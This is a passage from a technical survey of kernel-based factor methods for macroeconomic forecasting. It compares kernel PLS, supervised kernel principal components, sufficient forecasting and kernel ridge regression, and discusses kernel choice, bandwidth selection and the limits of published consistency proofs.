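ŷ* = ȳ + k*'R(S'KR)⁻¹S'ỹ

The residual r₁ is a combination of ỹ and Kỹ, so Kr₁ is a combination of Kỹ and K²ỹ. In general, the first L components span the same space as Kỹ, K²ỹ, …, Kᴸỹ. *Penalized Partial Least Squares Based on B-Splines Transformations* shows that the corresponding weights on the periods lie in the space spanned by ỹ, Kỹ, …, Kᴸ⁻¹ỹ. Each multiplication by K scales the part of ỹ along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so additional components let the forecaster correct the weights that a single multiplication imposes. In the x + x² example,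 the combination 2.96Kỹ − 1.98K²ỹ restores both parts to their correct size.

Kernel PLS often needs fewer components than a regression on kernel principal components. Rosipal and Trejo tried both on 100 noisy observations of the function sin|x|/|x|, with the noise's standard deviation at 56% of the signal's. On 80 separate test points, kernel PLS reached its lowest error with 1 component and kernel principal components with 10, and the lowest errors were about the same. They chose the number of components using the test errors, so the comparison shows how few components each method can use, not how well a forecaster could choose the number in advance.

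A second experiment used artificial outcomes generated from measurements of 80 corn samples, with the number of components chosen by cross-validation on the 60 training samples. With nonlinear kernels, kernel PLS used on average less than 80% as many components as kernel principal component analysis, and accuracy was broadly similar. With a linear kernel, the two methods used about the same number of components. Neither experiment used time series.

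Jat and Padha use a single factor in all their forecasting tests. They cite Kelly and Pruitt's finding that one automatic proxy is enough if all the relevant factors have the same variance, and usually captures most of the predictable variation if the variances are close. One is enough in the equal case because, when every eigenvector that matters for the target has the same eigenvalue, multiplying by K preserves their proportions and the first factor already has the right shape. In the x + x² example these eigenvalues differ, but one factor still explains 95% of the target's variation.

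### Replacing covariance with a measure of dependence

Barshan, Ghodsi and colleagues (2010), in *Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, start from a broader aim, which is to find the directions on which the target depends most, whether or not the dependence is linear. They measure it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This applies one kernel to the predictors and another to the target, and measures the size of the covariance between the two sets of features. With sufficiently rich kernels, it is zero only if the two variables are independent. The sample version is

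HSIC = tr(KL) / (T − 1)²

where L is now the centred Gram matrix of the target and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Barshan and colleagues build a factor by replacing K in this expression with the inner products of the factor scores. For one factor f = ΦV, where the direction V has length one, the forecaster maximises f'Lf. If L is the identity matrix, so that each outcome is similar only to itself, the objective becomes f'f and the method reduces to kernel principal components.

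A linear kernel on the target gives L = ỹỹ', and the quantity to maximise becomes

f'ỹỹ'f = (f'ỹ)² = (V'Φ'ỹ)²

Among unit vectors V, V'Φ'ỹ is largest when V points in the same direction as Φ'ỹ. The factor is then proportional to ΦΦ'ỹ = Kỹ. So with a linear kernel on the target, supervised kernel principal components have the same first direction as kernel PLS and the kernel three-pass filter.

The methods differ after the first direction. With a linear target kernel, Barshan and colleagues' method cannot extract a second direction, because the matrix ỹỹ' has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Kernel PLS can continue because it deflates K and replaces the target with a residual. A nonlinear target kernel allows Barshan and colleagues' method to produce further directions, but these may not help forecast the level of inflation. If the features of the target include y², for instance, the method also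 favors a factor that is high before large movements of either sign. Such a factor could help forecast volatility but contribute nothing to a linear regression for the level. Their derivation also assumes independent observations, whereas consecutive months of economic data are dependent.

### Linear factors first, nonlinear indices afterwards

Sufficient forecasting, which Jianqing Fan, Lingzhou Xue and Jiawei Yao published in 2017, places the nonlinearity at a later stage. The forecaster first extracts ordinary principal components from the panel, then looks for a few weighted sums of them, called indices, that contain everything the factors reveal about the target. The target may be any function of these indices:

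yₜ₊ₕ = g(b₁'Fₜ, …, b_q'Fₜ, εₜ₊ₕ)

where g is unknown and q is smaller than the number of factors. To find the indices, the forecaster sorts the periods into groups by the value of the target, averages the factors within each group, and takes the directions in which these averages differ most. This technique is called sliced inverse regression. Only afterwards does the forecaster estimate g.

Jat and Padha explain that sufficient forecasting belongs to a broader family of methods in which the link between the indices and the target is nonlinear, whereas their own filter uses nonlinear features and a linear link. They also regard sufficient forecasting as only partly supervised, because its first step extracts linear factors without using the target. If a nonlinear signal appears in only a few series and those series don't enter the leading factors, it is lost before the search for indices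 begins. But the first step also reduces the panel to a handful of factors, and estimating a flexible function of one or two indices is then much easier than searching a huge feature space.

Sliced inverse regression can also miss a symmetric relationship. In the inventory example, suppose that the inventory ratio x is one of the linear factors and that output depends on −x². Months with weak output then include equal numbers of very high and very low ratios, so the average ratio is zero, as it is in months with strong output. Since the group averages do not differ, sliced inverse regression finds no index, even though x determines the target. Barshan and colleagues note that inverse regression also needs strong assumptions about the distribution of the predictors, such as an elliptical shape like that of the normal distribution. With a suitable kernel, a kernel factor can represent x² without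 asymmetry or an elliptical distribution.

### Kernel ridge regression and the weight on each direction

Kernel ridge regression dispenses with factors and regresses the target on all M features at once. To keep the M coefficients w under control, the forecaster minimises

Σₜ (ỹₜ − w'φ(xₜ))² + λ‖w‖²

where the features have mean zero. Here λ without a subscript is a penalty that the forecaster chooses, while λᵢ will denote the i-th eigenvalue of K. The best w is a combination of the observed periods, w = Φ'α, as it was for the principal directions. Solving for the T weights gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹ỹ, and therefore

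ŷ = ȳ + K(K + λI)⁻¹ỹ

For a new period, the centred similarities k*' replace the first K. The inverse exists for any positive λ.

All of these methods can be compared by the weight they put on each eigenvector of K. Let uᵢ be the i-th eigenvector with length one, and let cᵢ = uᵢ'ỹ be the amount of it in the target. Each method's fitted values are then the mean plus a sum of terms wᵢcᵢuᵢ, and only the weights wᵢ differ. A weight of one reproduces that part of the target in full. The last two columns of the table show the weights for the target x + x²:

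| Method | Weight wᵢ | Direction x (λ₁ = 0.98) | Direction x² (λ₂ = 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel principal components, r = 1 | 1 if i ≤ r, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One supervised factor | bλᵢ | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Kernel ridge, λ = 0.5 | λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The weights for the supervised factor follow from f = Kỹ = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢuᵢ. Since the scores of the i-th kernel principal component are √λᵢ·uᵢ, this is the sum of all the component scores, each multiplied by √λᵢ·cᵢ, which is proportional to its covariance with the target. The third-pass regression then multiplies the whole factor by a common slope,

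b = Σλᵢcᵢ² / Σλᵢ²cᵢ²

which is 1.10 in the example. A weight can exceed one, as it does for x, because a single slope has to serve every direction. The slope also depends on the target, so the fitted values are not a fixed linear function of ỹ, as they are for the other two methods with r and λ given.

All three methods give less weight to directions with small eigenvalues, and Rosipal and Trejo explain why. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the least squares coefficient on direction i has variance σ²/λᵢ, which becomes very large when λᵢ is small. Dropping the direction removes this variance, and ridge regression with penalty λ reduces it to σ²λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)². Both can bias the forecast, because the direction may matter for the target.

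When the ridge penalty λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the ridge weight λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) is close to λᵢ/λ, so the ridge weights are roughly proportional to the eigenvalues, like those of the supervised factor. The one-factor kernel filter therefore has nearly the same relative weights as a very heavily penalised kernel ridge regression, but its third pass scales the result back up to fit the target.

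Even with supervision, the forecast therefore still depends on the variance ranking. A direction that is unrelated to the target in the long run will still have some chance correlation with it in a short sample, and a large eigenvalue magnifies that correlation. Suppose the target consists almost entirely of one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, and an irrelevant direction has an eigenvalue of 100. With 120 independent months, a chance correlation of 0.1 is common. The irrelevant direction then enters the factor with a weight of 100 × 0.1 = 10, against about 1 for the useful one. A second component can correct most of this error, but every extra component also fits more of the noise in the target. If the kernel is so narrow that no two months are similar, Kỹ is nearly a copy of ỹ, so even the first factor merely reproduces the target's sample values.

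## Choosing the kernel and its width

The kernel determines which functions of the predictors can become factors. It also sets how much variance each function has, and therefore which ones rank first. Economic forecasters have mostly used polynomial, RBF and sigmoid kernels.

### Polynomial kernels

The polynomial kernel of degree d is

k(x, z) = (x'z + 1)ᵈ

The features of the polynomial kernel of degree d are a constant and all products of up to d predictor values, including powers of a single predictor. The degree has to be a whole number. Smola, Ovari and Williamson, in *Regularization with Dot-Product Kernels*, proved that a fractional power such as 1.5 does not give a valid kernel.

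A regression on these features fits one polynomial to the whole range of the data. The fitted curve can turn at most d − 1 times as a single predictor varies, and it keeps growing outside the range of past readings. Extreme months therefore have a large influence. With 120 standardised predictors, a typical month has ‖x‖² ≈ 120, and its quadratic kernel value with itself is 121² = 14,641. If every reading in a crisis month is three times as large, the value is 1,081², about 80 times higher.

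The formula contains no width parameter, but scaling the data has the same effect. Exterkate, Groenen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Nonlinear Forecasting With Many Predictors Using Kernel Ridge Regression* that dividing every predictor by σ divides the linear features by σ and the quadratic ones by σ². A large σ therefore makes the kernel closer to linear.

### The RBF kernel

The RBF kernel is

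k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

Since ‖x − z‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2x'z, it can also be written as a sum over polynomial degrees j:

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x‖²) · exp(−γ‖z‖²) · Σⱼ (2γ)ʲ(x'z)ʲ / j!

The features are products of every degree, each multiplied by the damping term exp(−γ‖x‖²), which keeps them from becoming very large in extreme months. A month's kernel value with itself is exactly one, however unusual the month.

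The width parameter γ sets how much weight each degree gets. For a month paired with itself, degree j contributes e⁻ᵐmʲ/j! to the total of one, where m = 2γ‖x‖². These contributions are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean m. For a typical month with ‖x‖² = 120 and γ = 1/240, m is 1. Degrees 0 and 1 contribute 37% each, degree 2 contributes 18%, and all higher degrees together contribute 8%. With γ = 1, m is 240, and nearly all the weight falls on products of roughly 240 readings.

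An RBF kernel produces smooth functions, each a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the observed periods. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower, which lets the functions change more quickly.

### The sigmoid kernel

The sigmoid kernel is

k(x, z) = tanh(γx'z + c₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and c₀ is an offset that Kutateladze sets to 1. Similarity rises with the inner product and then flattens out, so the kernel suits relationships that saturate. It comes from neural networks, which often use tanh to transform their inputs.

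Strictly speaking, the sigmoid function is not a valid kernel. Smola and colleagues use a test for functions of s = x'z that have a Taylor series: for the function to be valid with any number of predictors, no coefficient in the series may be negative. With γ = 1, the series begins

tanh(c₀ + s) = tanh c₀ + (1 − tanh²c₀)·s − tanh c₀·(1 − tanh²c₀)·s² + …

The constant term is nonnegative only if c₀ ≥ 0, and the s² coefficient only if c₀ ≤ 0. That leaves c₀ = 0, but the series is then s − s³/3 + …, which has a negative cubic coefficient, so no offset makes every coefficient nonnegative. The Gram matrix from a particular dataset may still be positive semi-definite, as *An Empirical Approach For Probing the Definiteness of Kernels* (2018) points out.

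Kernel principal components use only the centred matrix, so the kernel need not be fully valid. For any vector c, c'Kc equals w'Gw, where w = (I − J)c has entries that sum to zero, so w'Gw only has to be non-negative for vectors w whose entries sum to zero. Lin and Lin proved in *A Study on Sigmoid Kernels for SVM* that the sigmoid kernel meets this weaker condition when γ is positive and c₀ is sufficiently negative, provided that no two observations are identical. If γ is also close to zero, the kernel behaves like an RBF kernel. They consider positive values of c₀ generally worse, but their application is classification rather than forecasting.

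In the three-period example, with x equal to −1, 0 and 1, a positive offset gives the direction x² a negative eigenvalue. With γ = 1 and c₀ = 1, the eigenvalue is 0.96 for x and −0.19 for x². With c₀ = −1, the eigenvalue for x² is +0.19. The score formula √λ·u does not give real numbers when λ is negative. Kutateladze's version, KU, still does, but a forecaster who ranks components by eigenvalue will put the x² component last and never use it.

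The computation therefore runs as usual, but the components no longer maximise variance in a single feature space. *Indefinite Kernels in Least Squares Support Vector Machines and Principal Component Analysis* (Huang, Maier and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a Gram matrix is the difference between two valid ones, each with its own feature map. In Kutateladze's setting, the s² coefficient is −0.32, so squares of the predictors enter with the wrong sign. Any forecasting advantage of this sigmoid kernel is therefore unlikely to come from U-shaped effects like the one in the inventory example.

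### The two limits of the width parameter

As γ approaches zero, the RBF kernel gives back ordinary linear factors. Kutateladze proves this as Proposition 2.2, and a short expansion shows why. For small γ,

Gₛₜ = 1 − γ‖xₛ − xₜ‖² + O(γ²) = 1 − γ‖xₛ‖² − γ‖xₜ‖² + 2γxₛ'xₜ + O(γ²)

where O(γ²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as γ². Centring removes the constant and every term that depends on only one of the two periods. It leaves xₛ'xₜ unchanged because the predictors already have mean zero. Therefore

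K/(2γ) → XX' as γ → 0

Dividing K by a number does not change its eigenvectors, and the regression absorbs the scale of the factors. As γ approaches zero, the forecasts therefore converge to those from linear principal components, provided the last eigenvalue kept differs from the first one dropped. Kutateladze's appendix gives one centring term the wrong sign, but the result holds. For the sigmoid kernel, K/γ tends to (1 − tanh²c₀)XX', which also gives linear factors. A forecaster who includes a very small γ among the candidates can therefore fall back on the linear method.

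At the other extreme, suppose that no two periods have identical readings. As γ grows, every similarity between different periods approaches zero, while each period keeps a similarity of one with itself. G then tends to the identity matrix I, and

K → (I − J)I(I − J) = I − J

Any vector v whose entries sum to zero satisfies (I − J)v = v, so K has T − 1 eigenvalues equal to one and a zero eigenvalue for the constant vector. All directions orthogonal to the constant vector therefore have the same variance, and the choice of leading components becomes arbitrary. This is one source of erratic forecasts in short samples.

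The three-period example passes from one limit to the other:

| γ | Eigenvalue for x | Eigenvalue for x² | Share of variation due to x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.0002 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.017 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.516 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50% |

For small γ, the first eigenvalue is about 4γ and the second about 2γ². Halving γ therefore roughly halves the nonlinear direction's share of the variance. Useful values of γ are large enough for nonlinear directions to appear among the leading components, but small enough for K to still distinguish strong directions from weak ones.

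### Why γ depends on the scale of the data

The choice of γ depends on the typical squared distance between periods. Two independent observations of a predictor with variance one have an expected squared difference of 2, so with 120 such predictors, the squared distance between two periods is about 240. With γ = 1, their similarity is e⁻²⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and K is practically at its limit for large γ, the identity matrix. With γ = 1/240, the similarity is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

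The appropriate γ depends on how the predictors are standardised. Kutateladze describes scaling each predictor so that its squared values sum to one over the window, which gives it a variance of about 1/T. In a window of 120 months, the typical squared distance is then 2, and γ = 1 gives a similarity of 0.14. If the predictors have variance one, the typical squared distance is 240, and the same kernel needs γ = 1/120. The definition of σ also varies between papers, with most forecasting papers using γ = 1/(2σ²) but Huang and colleagues using γ = 1/σ².

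Without standardisation, a single γ may not work at all. Ong, Smola and Williamson (2005) illustrate this with artificial data whose standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 1,000 in the other. No width suits both directions, and the high-variance direction dominates the result.

Standardising removes differences in units, but the distance between two months still depends on how many series of each kind the panel contains. In the 126-series version of FRED-MD, the 31 labour market series account for 25% of the average squared distance between months and the four stock market series for 3%. Two months with similar employment figures and very different stock markets will therefore count as similar under the kernel.

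### Many predictors can make the kernel nearly linear

A sensible γ does not guarantee nonlinear factors. If the 120 predictors are independent and normal, squared distances between periods have a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of only 31. With γ = 1/240, about two thirds of the similarities lie between 0.32 and 0.42. The exponential function is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. When a squared distance is one standard deviation from the mean, the linear term of the expansion changes the similarity by about 13%, and the quadratic term changes it by less than 1%.

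*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010) shows that when N and T grow together, the kernel matrices it studies behave essentially like those of linear methods. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (2012) reports the same convergence to a linear kernel matrix for sufficiently smooth functions of the inner product.

Economic predictors are far from independent, however, and a strong common factor changes the picture. Suppose that every predictor is

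xᵢₜ = (fₜ + eᵢₜ)/√2

where the factor fₜ and the noise terms eᵢₜ are independent with variance one. The factor then accounts for half of each predictor's variance. Across 120 predictors the noise nearly averages out, and the squared distance between two periods is approximately

‖xₛ − xₜ‖² ≈ 60(fₛ − fₜ)² + 120

With γ = 1/240, the similarity of two different periods is about 0.61·exp(−(fₛ − fₜ)²/4). It is 0.61 if the factor has the same value in both periods and 0.22 if the values are two standard deviations apart. This range is wide enough to allow real curvature in the forecast function.

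The noise multiplies all similarities between different periods by the same 0.61 and leaves the diagonal of G at one. The Gram matrix is therefore about 0.61 times an RBF matrix based on the factor alone, plus 0.39 times the identity matrix. After centring, the identity term raises all the eigenvalues but one by the same amount and does not change the eigenvectors. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) proves a related result that, under certain conditions, a kernel matrix computed from signal and noise together has the same spectral properties as one computed from the signal alone with a slightly different kernel. An RBF kernel can therefore find nonlinear functions of a few strong factors in a large panel, but it is much less likely to find a nonlinear effect confined to one or two series.

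### How a quadratic kernel can bury the factor

In Kutateladze's test, the quadratic kernel forecast worse than linear factors for every target and horizon. The calculation below, which uses the same one-factor panel, suggests a possible reason. It does not come from any of the published studies, and it assumes normal variables that are independent over time.

The quadratic kernel (x'z + 1)² depends only on inner products, so rotating the axes of the data does not change it. Choose the first axis to be g = Σᵢxᵢ/√120, which follows the factor closely and has variance 60.5. The other 119 axes, q₁ to q₁₁₉, contain only noise and have variance 0.5 each. In these coordinates, the features are uncorrelated, so their variances are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix:

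| Feature | Number | Variance of each | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor squared, g² | 1 | 7,320.5 | 39.9% |
| Factor, √2·g | 1 | 121 | 0.7% |
| Factor times noise, √2·g·qₖ | 119 | 60.5 | 39.3% |
| Noise, √2·qₖ | 119 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Squares and products of noise | 7,140 | 0.5 | 19.5% |

The squared factor f² has about 60 times the variance of the factor f, so it becomes the first component. If the target depends linearly on f and f is symmetric, this component is useless because f and f² are uncorrelated.

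In a long sample the factor would come second, but a window of 120 months is too short to separate it from the 119 products of factor and noise. The factor's eigenvalue in K is about 120 × 121 = 14,520. The products add about 7,200fₜ² to the diagonal entry of K for month t, or 28,800 when the factor is two standard deviations from its mean. K's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as its largest diagonal entry, so the products generate components with more variance than the factor. These components mostly single out individual extreme months. A forecaster who keeps up to six components may never obtain a clean version of the linear factor.

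This explanation depends on the scaling. Dividing the predictors by σ reduces the ratio of the two leading variances from 60.5 to 60.5/σ². With the scaling that Kutateladze describes, σ² is about 120, the ratio is 0.5, and the linear factor ranks first again. The calculation can explain the poor forecasts only if the test used predictors with variance one. Otherwise the poor forecasts need another explanation, such as the inefficiency from superfluous squared terms that Kutateladze mentions. It applies more directly to linear principal components extracted from all levels, squares and cross-products, a method that Exterkate and colleagues dropped after poor preliminary results.

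Exterkate and colleagues largely avoid the problem in kernel ridge regression. For the quadratic kernel, they choose σ from five values that run from half to eight times √((N + 2)/2). With 120 predictors, σ = √((N + 2)/2) gives σ² = 61, and the factor and its square then have almost exactly the same variance. The factor has more variance than its square at the three larger values, and clearly less only at the smallest.

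### Setting γ from typical distances

The simplest rule for choosing the width of an RBF kernel is the median heuristic. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) defines it as setting the squared bandwidth to the median squared distance between all pairs of observations, which here are periods. If the kernel formula omits the factor of 2, γ is one over that median, and two periods at the median distance have a similarity of 0.37. If the formula includes it, γ is half as large and the similarity is 0.61.

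*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* also shows that the squared bandwidth is about twice the sum of the predictors' variances, or 2N for standardised data. The mean squared distance over all pairs is exactly 2N if every predictor has a sample variance of one in the window, however correlated the predictors or the months are. The median can be lower. In the one-factor panel it is about 175, compared with a mean of 240.

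Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call the rule a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why. They analyze tests of whether two samples have the same distribution, not forecasting. Because the rule ignores the target, it cannot overfit the target, but it also gives the same γ whether or not the target depends linearly on the factors.

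Serial correlation leaves the average distance unchanged but makes adjacent months much closer than distant ones. If the predictors have an average autocorrelation of 0.9 from one month to the next, adjacent months are about 24 apart instead of 240. With γ = 1/240, their similarity is 0.90. With γ = 0.02, it is 0.62, while months at the typical distance have a similarity of 0.008. A narrow kernel then mainly measures how close two months are in time.

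A change in the average level of the predictors has a similar effect. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) gives the expected squared distance between observations from two distributions as 2N times the common variance, plus the squared difference in means. If 60 of the 120 predictors shift by one standard deviation mid-window, the expected squared distance between months on opposite sides of the shift is 300 instead of 240.

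### Setting γ by validation

Validation chooses the γ that best predicts outcomes left out of the estimation. Exterkate and colleagues leave out one month at a time, forecast it from all the others, and select the settings with the lowest mean squared error. In kernel ridge regression this requires only one fit for each combination of settings. In the simplest case, the error for month t is

yₜ − ŷ₍₋ₜ₎ = αₜ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ₜₜ

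where ŷ₍₋ₜ₎ is the forecast made without month t, αₜ is its weight in the full fit, and the denominator is the t-th diagonal entry of a matrix that the forecaster has already computed.

They favour the RBF kernel because the forecaster does not have to specify the form of the nonlinearity in advance. Their grid for σ runs from half to eight times σ₀ = √c/π, where c is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. For 120 predictors, σ₀ is about 3.9, and the five values in the grid give very different kernels:

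| σ | γ | Similarity at squared distance 240 |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀/2 | 0.135 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| σ₀ | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 2σ₀ | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 4σ₀ | 0.0021 | 0.60 |
| 8σ₀ | 0.0005 | 0.88 |

Leave-one-out validation tends to select too large a γ when the data are serially correlated. When the forecaster leaves out June, the sample still contains May and July, which have similar predictors and outcomes. At a 12-month horizon, the outcomes for May and June are growth over the following 12 months, so they have 11 months in common. A narrow kernel can therefore do well in validation by merely copying the neighbours' outcomes. It cannot do this in a real forecast, because the latest known outcome belongs to a month h periods earlier. A modified procedure due to Jeffrey Racine addresses the dependence between the omitted month and the rest of the sample. Exterkate and colleagues tried it and found no appreciable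 difference in their results, though their ridge penalty also restrains a narrow kernel.

Jat and Padha split each window into two halves, estimate on one, forecast the other, and then swap them. They try 15,000 values of σ between 0.001 and 15 and choose the one with the highest average R². Most omitted quarters have no close neighbour in the estimation half, so serial correlation is a problem only near the boundary between the halves. But each fit uses only about 60 of the window's 119 quarters, and the best width for 60 quarters may be too wide for 119. One of the two fits also forecasts the past from the future, and a change in the economy halfway through the window affects both. Jat and Padha acknowledge that this kind of validation is not ideal for time series and say they use it to save computing time.

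If their 176 predictors have variance one, the typical squared distance between two observations is 352. Every σ below about 4.2, more than a quarter of their grid, then gives a typical similarity below 0.00005. The largest σ, 15, gives 0.46, still some way from the linear limit.

Within each window, Kutateladze predicts the last five available observations one after another and picks the γ with the lowest average error. This procedure never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones, and the choice can adapt to recent conditions. But five errors are very few, and serial correlation reduces the information they contain. Suppose that each 12-month forecast error is the average of 12 independent, normal monthly shocks. Five consecutive squared errors then contain about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, so a single unusual month can determine the choice of γ. At a one-month horizon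 the errors do not overlap, so under the same assumption all five are independent.

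## What the consistency proofs establish

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true quantity as the sample grows. Most of the theorems below also give a rate of convergence. An error of order 1/√T, written O_p(1/√T), is very likely to stay below c/√T in large samples, for some constant c. Quadrupling the sample then roughly halves the error. The rate alone doesn't determine the size of the error at T = 120, because c is usually unknown.

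### Finite feature spaces

Kutateladze adapts a theorem that Bai and Ng published in 2002 for linear factors. The theorem assumes that M is finite and that the transformed predictors have a factor structure of their own:

φ(xₜ) = ΛFₜ + eₜ

where Λ now has one row for each of the M features. For each period t, the estimated factors then satisfy

‖F̂ₜ − H'Fₜ‖ = O_p(1/min(√M, √T))

The matrix H mixes the factors without losing information, and the forecasting regression undoes the mixing. Consistency requires both M and T to grow. For a given kernel, M depends only on the number of predictors, N, so increasing M means adding predictors.

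The theorem allows some dependence over time, which suits economic data. Two other assumptions are more demanding. The factors must be pervasive, meaning that Λ'Λ/M converges to a full-rank matrix, so no factor is confined to a vanishing share of the features. The noise terms eₜ must also be at most weakly correlated across features.

Polynomial kernels have finitely many features, but they can fail these conditions even when the original panel has a factor structure. With the kernel (x'z + 1)² and 120 predictors, only 120 of the 7,380 non-constant features are linear. With N predictors, the linear share is 2/(N + 3), which goes to zero as N grows, so a factor that appears only in the linear features is not pervasive. The noise condition can fail as well. In the one-factor panel used earlier to study kernel widths, the products x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ both contain the noise in x₁ multiplied by the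 factor. Each product of two different predictors shares a predictor with 236 other such products, and this number rises with N.

### Infinite feature spaces

Kutateladze notes that this theorem does not extend to kernels with infinitely many features, such as the RBF kernel. For these he instead proves, without assuming a factor model, that the sample eigenvectors converge to those of the true covariance of the features, provided that the observations are independent, k(x, x) never exceeds some bound κ, and the eigenvalues are distinct.

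The proof has two steps. Let C be the true covariance of the features and Ĉ the sample version, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of K/T. With probability at least 1 − e^(−τ), for any positive τ,

‖Ĉ − C‖ < (1 + √(τ/2)) · 2κ/√T

The next step converts an error in the covariance into an error in an eigenvector. Let δ be the eigengap. If two directions have almost the same variance, a small sampling error can rotate one into the other, so the bound has δ in the denominator:

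‖ψ̂ᵢ − ψᵢ‖ ≤ 4‖Ĉ − C‖/δ, provided that ‖Ĉ − C‖ < δ/4

Here ψᵢ is the true eigenvector and ψ̂ᵢ is its estimate, both of length one. Combining the steps gives a bound of (1 + √(τ/2)) · 8κ/(δ√T), which goes to zero as T grows.

Unlike most results of this kind, the bound has explicit constants, so it is possible to check it at realistic sample sizes. The RBF kernel has κ = 1. Two vectors of length one, with their signs chosen to agree, differ by at most √2 ≈ 1.41, so any larger bound is uninformative. With an eigengap of 0.1, the values are:

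| Months | Years | Leading term, 8/(0.1√T) | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| 807 (all of FRED-MD) | 67 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 3,200 | 267 | 1.41 | 3.1 |
| 16,000 | 1,333 | 0.63 | 1.41 |

Even the leading term is uninformative with up to 3,200 months of data, and the 95% bound is uninformative up to about 15,800 months. The condition ‖Ĉ − C‖ < δ/4 is stricter, since the proof can guarantee it only beyond 6,400 months, even using the leading term alone.

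An eigengap of 0.1 is, if anything, large, because the eigenvalues of C sum to at most one for an RBF kernel. In the one-factor panel with γ = 1/240, the two largest eigenvalues are approximately 0.12 and 0.05, a gap of 0.07. Since the required T is proportional to 1/δ², this smaller gap would roughly double the sample sizes above.

The estimated eigenvectors may still be accurate. Kutateladze says that the proof uses crude inequalities and that a sharper bound may exist. A rough first-order calculation for the same panel, not taken from any published study, gives a typical error of about 0.2 for the first eigenvector at T = 120 if the months are independent. A forecaster also doesn't need each eigenvector separately. If two retained components rotate into each other, the regression produces the same forecast, so the relevant eigenvalue gap is between the last component kept and the first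 one dropped.

The independence assumption is harder to justify. Kutateladze acknowledges that the result does not cover dependent data, but suggests that the good forecasts in his empirical test indicate some convergence anyway. Those forecasts are weak evidence of convergence, since a factor can forecast well without being close to its population version.

He also applies the theorem to the sigmoid kernel because that kernel is bounded. But the sigmoid function is not a valid kernel with his offset of 1, so there is no single feature space in which to define C.

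### The kernel three-pass filter

Jat and Padha prove a result about the forecast itself:

ŷₜ₊ₕ − Eₜ(yₜ₊ₕ) = O_p(1/min(√M, √T))

where Eₜ(yₜ₊ₕ) = β₀ + β'fₜ is the best forecast from the true relevant factors fₜ. They first show that the estimated factors converge to Hfₜ and the estimated coefficients to Gβ, both at the same rate. Since H'G is the identity matrix, the two rotations cancel when the coefficients multiply the factors.

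Like Kutateladze's theorem for finite M, the result assumes pervasive factors in the transformed predictors and weakly correlated noise. It also assumes that the proxies move only with the relevant factors, that there are exactly as many proxies as relevant factors, and that the factors have different variances.

The theorem therefore covers Jat and Padha's single-factor forecasting tests only if there is exactly one relevant factor. It excludes the case of several factors with equal variances, in which one estimated factor would be enough. *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares When a Large Number of Predictors Are Available* shows that, when the leading eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix are all distinct, the best number of factors for linear partial least squares is the number of common factors correlated with the target.

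Jat and Padha also dispute the rates in the original linear paper. Kelly and Pruitt proved that the linear filter's forecast converges to the best forecast as N and T grow. By Jat and Padha's account, Kelly and Pruitt put the forecast error at O_p(1/√T), whatever the relative size of N. In their proof, Kelly and Pruitt introduce an intermediate quantity ỹ, show that ŷ − ỹ is of order 1/√T, and then state that √T·ỹ converges to the best forecast. Jat and Padha object that √T·ỹ grows without limit, because ỹ does not shrink. They presume that Kelly and Pruitt meant √T(ỹ − Eₜy) → 0, and argue that this is false too, because ỹ − Eₜy contains random terms of order 1/√N and 1/√T.

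The slower rate closely resembles the one for linear principal components with strong loadings, where *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) gives the forecast's convergence rate as min(√N, √T). The dispute has little effect on the rate for the kernel filter, since with 7,380 features and 120 months the smaller term is √T on either account. It affects inference more, because these concerns led Jat and Padha not to derive a limiting distribution, so their theory provides no confidence intervals for the forecasts.

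### Whether the theorem covers the RBF kernel

Jat and Padha use the RBF kernel in every application, but it does not satisfy their assumptions. These assumptions require Λ'Λ/M to converge to the identity matrix, so the common part of a period's features, ΛFₜ, has a squared length of about M‖Fₜ‖², which grows without limit as M does. With an RBF kernel, however, the squared length of φ(xₜ) is k(xₜ, xₜ) = 1 in every period. The noise cannot cancel a common part this large, because the assumptions make the two nearly orthogonal.

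For a finite M, multiplying every feature by √M would fix the scale. But an RBF kernel has infinitely many features even with one predictor, so M cannot grow with N. The features' total variance is at most one, so their average variance is zero. A different proof might still work, because in the one-factor panel the leading eigenvalues settle at fixed values as N grows and γ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the noise spreads over more and more directions. A theorem about that limit would depend on N instead of M, but Jat and Padha do not prove one.

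Recent work on linear factors relaxes the pervasiveness assumption. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) proves that forecasts can be consistent even when factors are weak, if the method selects a subset of predictors at each stage and recovers only the factors relevant to the target. Like scaled principal components, this selection does not carry over directly to feature space.

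### Kernel partial least squares

The theory of kernel partial least squares (PLS) does not rely on a factor model. It is also relevant to the kernel three-pass filter, which gives the same forecasts as kernel PLS when it uses automatic proxies.

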